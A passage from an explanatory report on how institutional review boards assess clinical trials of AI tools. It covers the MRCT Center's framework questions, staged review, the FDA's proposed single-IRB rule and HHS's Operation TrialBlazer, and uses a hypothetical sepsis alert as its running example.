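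- *Human agency and oversight:* Will a person have to approve the AI's recommendation before anyone acts on it?
- *Technical robustness and safety:* How will researchers notice and respond to unexpected events?
- *Privacy, confidentiality and data governance:* What happens to the data of people who withdraw?
- *Transparency:* How far can anyone explain the model's decisions?
- *Representativeness and fairness:* Do the training data represent the people with the disease?
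- *Informed consent:* Should researchers ask for consent even if the study qualifies for a waiver?

The consent question goes further than the regulations require, but it is legitimate because federal rules allow an IRB to waive consent and never force it to.

Many of the 28 questions are hard to use without technical help. One is whether developers have done "adequate validation testing", and a board with no statistician may be unable to judge the answer. If the sponsor replies that the model found 45 of 50 cancers, the board needs someone who knows that the true detection rate could plausibly be below 80 per cent. The framework advises boards to consult an expert on complex issues and warns that they may not get complete information about proprietary algorithms. It does not say what a board should do if the missing information is the error rate, although the board can withhold approval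 until it receives that information.

The framework has two smaller problems. It lists participant selection as a use of AI in deployment but gives recruitment only the short checklist for administrative uses, so a board could review the same algorithm much more closely under one heading than the other. It also refers readers to the FDA's guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, which the agency withdrew seven months after the framework came out. No federal agency is responsible for the updates that a document like this needs.

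### Staged review and supplemental questions

The MRCT Center took its three stages from a 2024 white paper by Eto, Lifson and David Vidal of the Mayo Clinic. Eto and Lifson also sat on the MRCT Center's task force, so agreement between the two frameworks is weak evidence that either is right. The 2026 version by Eto and colleagues bases the depth of review on the project's maturity and its potential effect on people.

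Staged review is attractive mainly because a board doesn't ask for trial-level evidence from a team that is still exploring old data. For the sepsis alert, an early review would focus on the records and privacy. The board would ask about nurses and missed cases only once there was a model to test.

The drawback is that projects can return to earlier stages. Eto and colleagues themselves describe AI development as non-linear and iterative. If the sponsor of the sepsis alert retrains the model halfway through the trial, the study is in deployment but the new version has only just left development. A board that looks only at the latest stage could miss a problem in the new training data. Boards should repeat the questions from earlier stages whenever the model changes.

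Eto and colleagues also argue that AI shifts risk from individual research subjects to larger populations. Under federal regulations, review boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research when they assess its risks. A framework cannot change that rule, and the rule limits how far a board can consider those wider risks.

In *Informing the Ethical Review of Human Subjects Research Utilizing Artificial Intelligence*, Makridis, Boese and colleagues (2023) at the Department of Veterans Affairs proposed a simpler approach, which is to add questions about AI to the ordinary IRB application. Investigators would have to answer them at the start, in terms that reviewers without AI expertise can follow. For the sepsis alert, the hospital's team would have to explain the model, whereas the MRCT Center's framework leaves reviewers to work through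 the questions themselves. A board could combine the two approaches by turning the framework's questions on deployment into a form and returning any application that left the error rates blank.

Advarra, WCG's main competitor, published a framework of its own in April 2026.

### Do the checklists work?

The Veterans Affairs researchers piloted their questions and reported that reviews became quicker and reviewers found it easier to assess a project's risks. That is encouraging, but reviewers can feel more confident without catching more errors. The MRCT Center's framework includes no results from boards that have used it, and Eto and colleagues published their framework as a policy brief, a format for proposals.

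In a better and fairly inexpensive test, researchers could send 40 boards a realistic protocol with ten planted flaws, such as test data that overlap with the training data, or a plan that counts false alarms but not missed cases. They could give half the boards a checklist and count the flaws each group found. They should also count the unnecessary changes each group requested, because a long checklist could slow down good studies without making bad ones safer. Until someone runs such a test, boards have reason to use a checklist as a prompt, but little reason to treat a completed one as proof of a good review.

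WCG and Advarra sell IRB review, so they have a commercial interest in how people think AI studies should be reviewed. A respected framework can attract customers, and a complicated one can lead a small hospital to pay a specialist board instead of using its own. But these companies see far more protocols than most university boards, and the MRCT Center's task force included many people who work for neither. The framework is free to download, and its licence allows noncommercial adaptation, so a university can rewrite it for its own board, though a rival company that charges for reviews might need permission.

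A hospital can check a framework for bias by looking at what it leaves out. For example, the MRCT Center's framework does not discuss when a hospital should prefer its own board to a commercial one. That question becomes more important if the FDA requires many hospitals to share one board.

### The FDA's single-IRB proposal

The government could send each trial to one board that knows the subject instead of training every board. This was impossible for device trials until 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act removed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act's requirement that the reviewing board be local. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed requiring US institutions in the same clinical investigation to rely on a single IRB.

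Sources conflict on how far the proposal has progressed. WCG reported that the FDA expected to issue a final rule in December 2024, but the FDA did not issue one then. In June 2026, HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a roadmap for speeding up clinical trials, described the FDA as still "considering rulemaking". The roadmap cites the government's agenda entry for the 2022 proposal, so this is probably the same rule. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) noted that month that the change would need formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year.

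The rule was therefore not final in June, and the FDA does not appear to have finalised it by December 2026. Under the proposal, a final rule would take effect a year after publication and cover only studies that an IRB first approved after it took effect. Even a rule published at the end of 2026 would not affect an AI trial until late 2027.

The rule may exclude most AI device trials when it is issued. The FDA proposed exceptions for nonsignificant-risk device studies and for device studies exempt from the IDE rules. The agency reasoned that these studies pose less risk and often do not aim to bring a new device to market, so the savings might not cover the cost of setting up agreements between hospitals. The table shows the result for an AI device trial at 20 US hospitals.

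| Trial | Single IRB now | Single IRB under the 2022 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Privately funded, significant risk | Optional | Required, with rare exceptions |
| Privately funded, nonsignificant risk or IDE-exempt | Optional | Optional |
| Federally funded | Usually required by the Common Rule | Usually required by the Common Rule |

Expert review would help most with the studies in the middle row, where the IRB may be the only outside body that looks at the model before patients encounter it. The FDA's argument about setup costs is reasonable for a simple study of a cleared device, but weaker for a new sepsis alert that twenty boards, none with a statistician, have each classified as nonsignificant risk.

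The other exceptions cover studies for which a law requires more than one board, drug studies exempt from the IND rules, and studies of highly specialised products that only a few experts in scattered places understand. The FDA expected the last exception to be needed rarely. It also asked whether to add exceptions for trials with few sites, perhaps five or fewer, and for populations whose needs a single board could not properly consider.

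### Pooled expertise and local knowledge

The best evidence for using a single board is about speed. FDA cites a study of the National Cancer Institute's central IRB, in which sites using the central board took less than 48 hours on average to reopen a trial after a major protocol change, while those using their own boards took 40.5 days. The study was not about AI, and hospitals that join a central system may be better organised in other ways. Still, the gap is large, and it matters for AI because a sponsor may need to replace a faulty model quickly. A trial that waits six weeks for the last hospital's approval may also run two versions of the software at once.

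The FDA estimated that the rule would save between $87 million and $882 million a year after costs. The high figure is about ten times the low one, so the estimate is more useful as evidence that the rule would save money than as a measure of how much.

A single board can also see patterns across hospitals that local boards cannot. If a sepsis alert misses one patient in each of 20 hospitals, each local board learns of one expected event. A board that receives all 20 reports can calculate the overall rate and check whether most of the missed patients had kidney disease. The FDA makes a similar argument about safety reports, and adds that its inspectors could cover more trial sites by visiting one board. This would help because the agency conducts only about 130 inspections a year.

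Expertise is less certain to improve. A board that reviews dozens of AI trials can justify hiring a statistician and a software engineer, but the FDA's proposal would not require it to. Relying on one board also removes the chance that another will notice what the first missed. If five boards worked independently and each had a 30 per cent chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one would spot it would be 83 per cent. A single board would have to be much better than any of the five to match that. In practice the advantage of several boards is smaller, because they all read the same summary from the sponsor, and a board that finds a flaw may fix it only at its own hospital.

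According to FDA, hospitals have been reluctant to rely on outside IRBs because they worry about the quality of the review, the IRB's compliance with the rules and the loss of local context. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a public-private partnership, concluded in a study that these concerns came partly from confusing the hospital's own duties with the IRB's. A hospital that relies on an outside IRB can still train its staff, check its contracts and refuse a trial.

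The FDA's argument for single-board review works better for drugs than for AI. The agency argued that when every site follows the same protocol, local reviews are unlikely to add protection beyond what a qualified single board can provide. A tablet has the same ingredients at every site, but how well an AI model works can depend on the hospital's laboratory equipment, how its staff record symptoms and who is available to respond to an alert. These local conditions affect the risks to participants, so both the ethical review and the hospital's own checks should cover them.

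The FDA already recommends that sites send a central board information about local conditions. For an AI trial, each hospital could send a short report listing its equipment and software versions, the staff who will respond to the output, and the results of running the model in the background on its own patients for a month. The central board would then have better local evidence than many local boards have now. Small hospitals might struggle to produce the report, but a hospital that cannot run the background test may not be ready to use the model in patient care.

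WCG expects that hospitals would have to accept the sponsor's choice of board or stay out of the trial. The FDA proposed no rule on who chooses the board, and wrote that it was unaware of difficulties that would justify one. Industry funds most multi-site research that the FDA regulates, so the change would probably send more work to commercial boards, including WCG's. A sponsor could choose a board with AI expertise or one that asks few questions. The FDA could reduce the risk of the latter by requiring the chosen board to record who assessed the model and what evidence they saw.

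### Operation TrialBlazer

The HHS roadmap of June 2026 is mainly about keeping early drug research in the United States. HHS warns that China and Australia can start trials faster, and says that IRB approval, contract negotiation and other requirements can delay a US drug trial by up to 13 months after the FDA has allowed it to proceed. That figure does not show how much of the delay comes from IRBs. The two affiliated boards that gave GAO their review times took about 18 weeks, or four months, and HHS describes budget and contract talks as key barriers.

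HHS attributes the IRB delays to two causes. In privately funded trials, several boards may review the same protocol, which the single-IRB rule would address. Some boards also wait for an IND to take effect before starting their review. The law does not require them to wait, so this could change without a new regulation.

The FDA plans to work on earlier IRB review through a pilot for first-in-human drug trials. It asked for comments on the pilot on 24 June (Ropes & Gray, *HHS Operation TrialBlazer FDA Moves to Accelerate and Modernize Clinical Development*, 2026) and formally announced it on 15 September (Wu, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, 2026). Under the roadmap, "qualified research institutions", such as university hospitals and companies that run trials, help a sponsor prepare its IND. The FDA reviews the parts of the application as they arrive and still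 makes the final decision.

The June proposal would also have these institutions support IRB review and prepare trial sites at the same time. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) welcomed this, calling the usual sequential process the largest source of avoidable delay in starting US trials. But with parallel review, an IRB may approve a protocol that the FDA then changes. A conflict of interest could also arise if a hospital helps prepare an application and its own IRB then reviews the trial. Using an outside IRB would be a sensible safeguard.

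The pilot is unlikely to improve AI oversight much. It covers drugs, so a trial of the sepsis alert would not qualify. A drug trial in which a model recommends doses might qualify, but the institutions assess only three parts of the application: pharmacology and toxicology, the clinical plan, and manufacturing. None of these is specifically about software, and an expert in drug toxicity may not know how to test a dosing model.

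Other parts of the roadmap could affect AI trials indirectly. NIH plans to expand SMART IRB, a national agreement that lets institutions rely on each other's boards. The expansion would make it easier for hospitals to share an expert board voluntarily, including for the nonsignificant-risk studies that the FDA's rule would leave out. The FDA also plans a tracker that would show drug sponsors when it has finished reviewing a protocol change. The tracker would not show whether the IRB had approved the change, so a sponsor updating a dosing model would still have to check with the board.

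A separate FDA proposal from 2022 would allow IRBs to end continuing review in certain circumstances, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders seek flexibility, greater harmonization*. That would save time on a study that has finished treating people and is only analysing data. It would be risky for a study whose model is still running, because in a nonsignificant-risk trial the board may first learn of falling accuracy from the yearly report. A board that drops the yearly review of such a study should instead ask for accuracy figures on a fixed schedule.

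HHS also wants trials to use more AI. In the roadmap, NIH plans to explore AI-enabled tools for recruitment, consent and follow-up in rural and other underserved communities, and the HHS office for health information technology hopes for software that automatically matches patients to trials. Boards will have to judge whether these tools overlook eligible patients or explain risks badly, but the roadmap's section on IRB reform contains no AI guidance or training for them. HHS has promised public roundtables on IRB reform and other obstacles to trials, where boards could ask for guidance and training.
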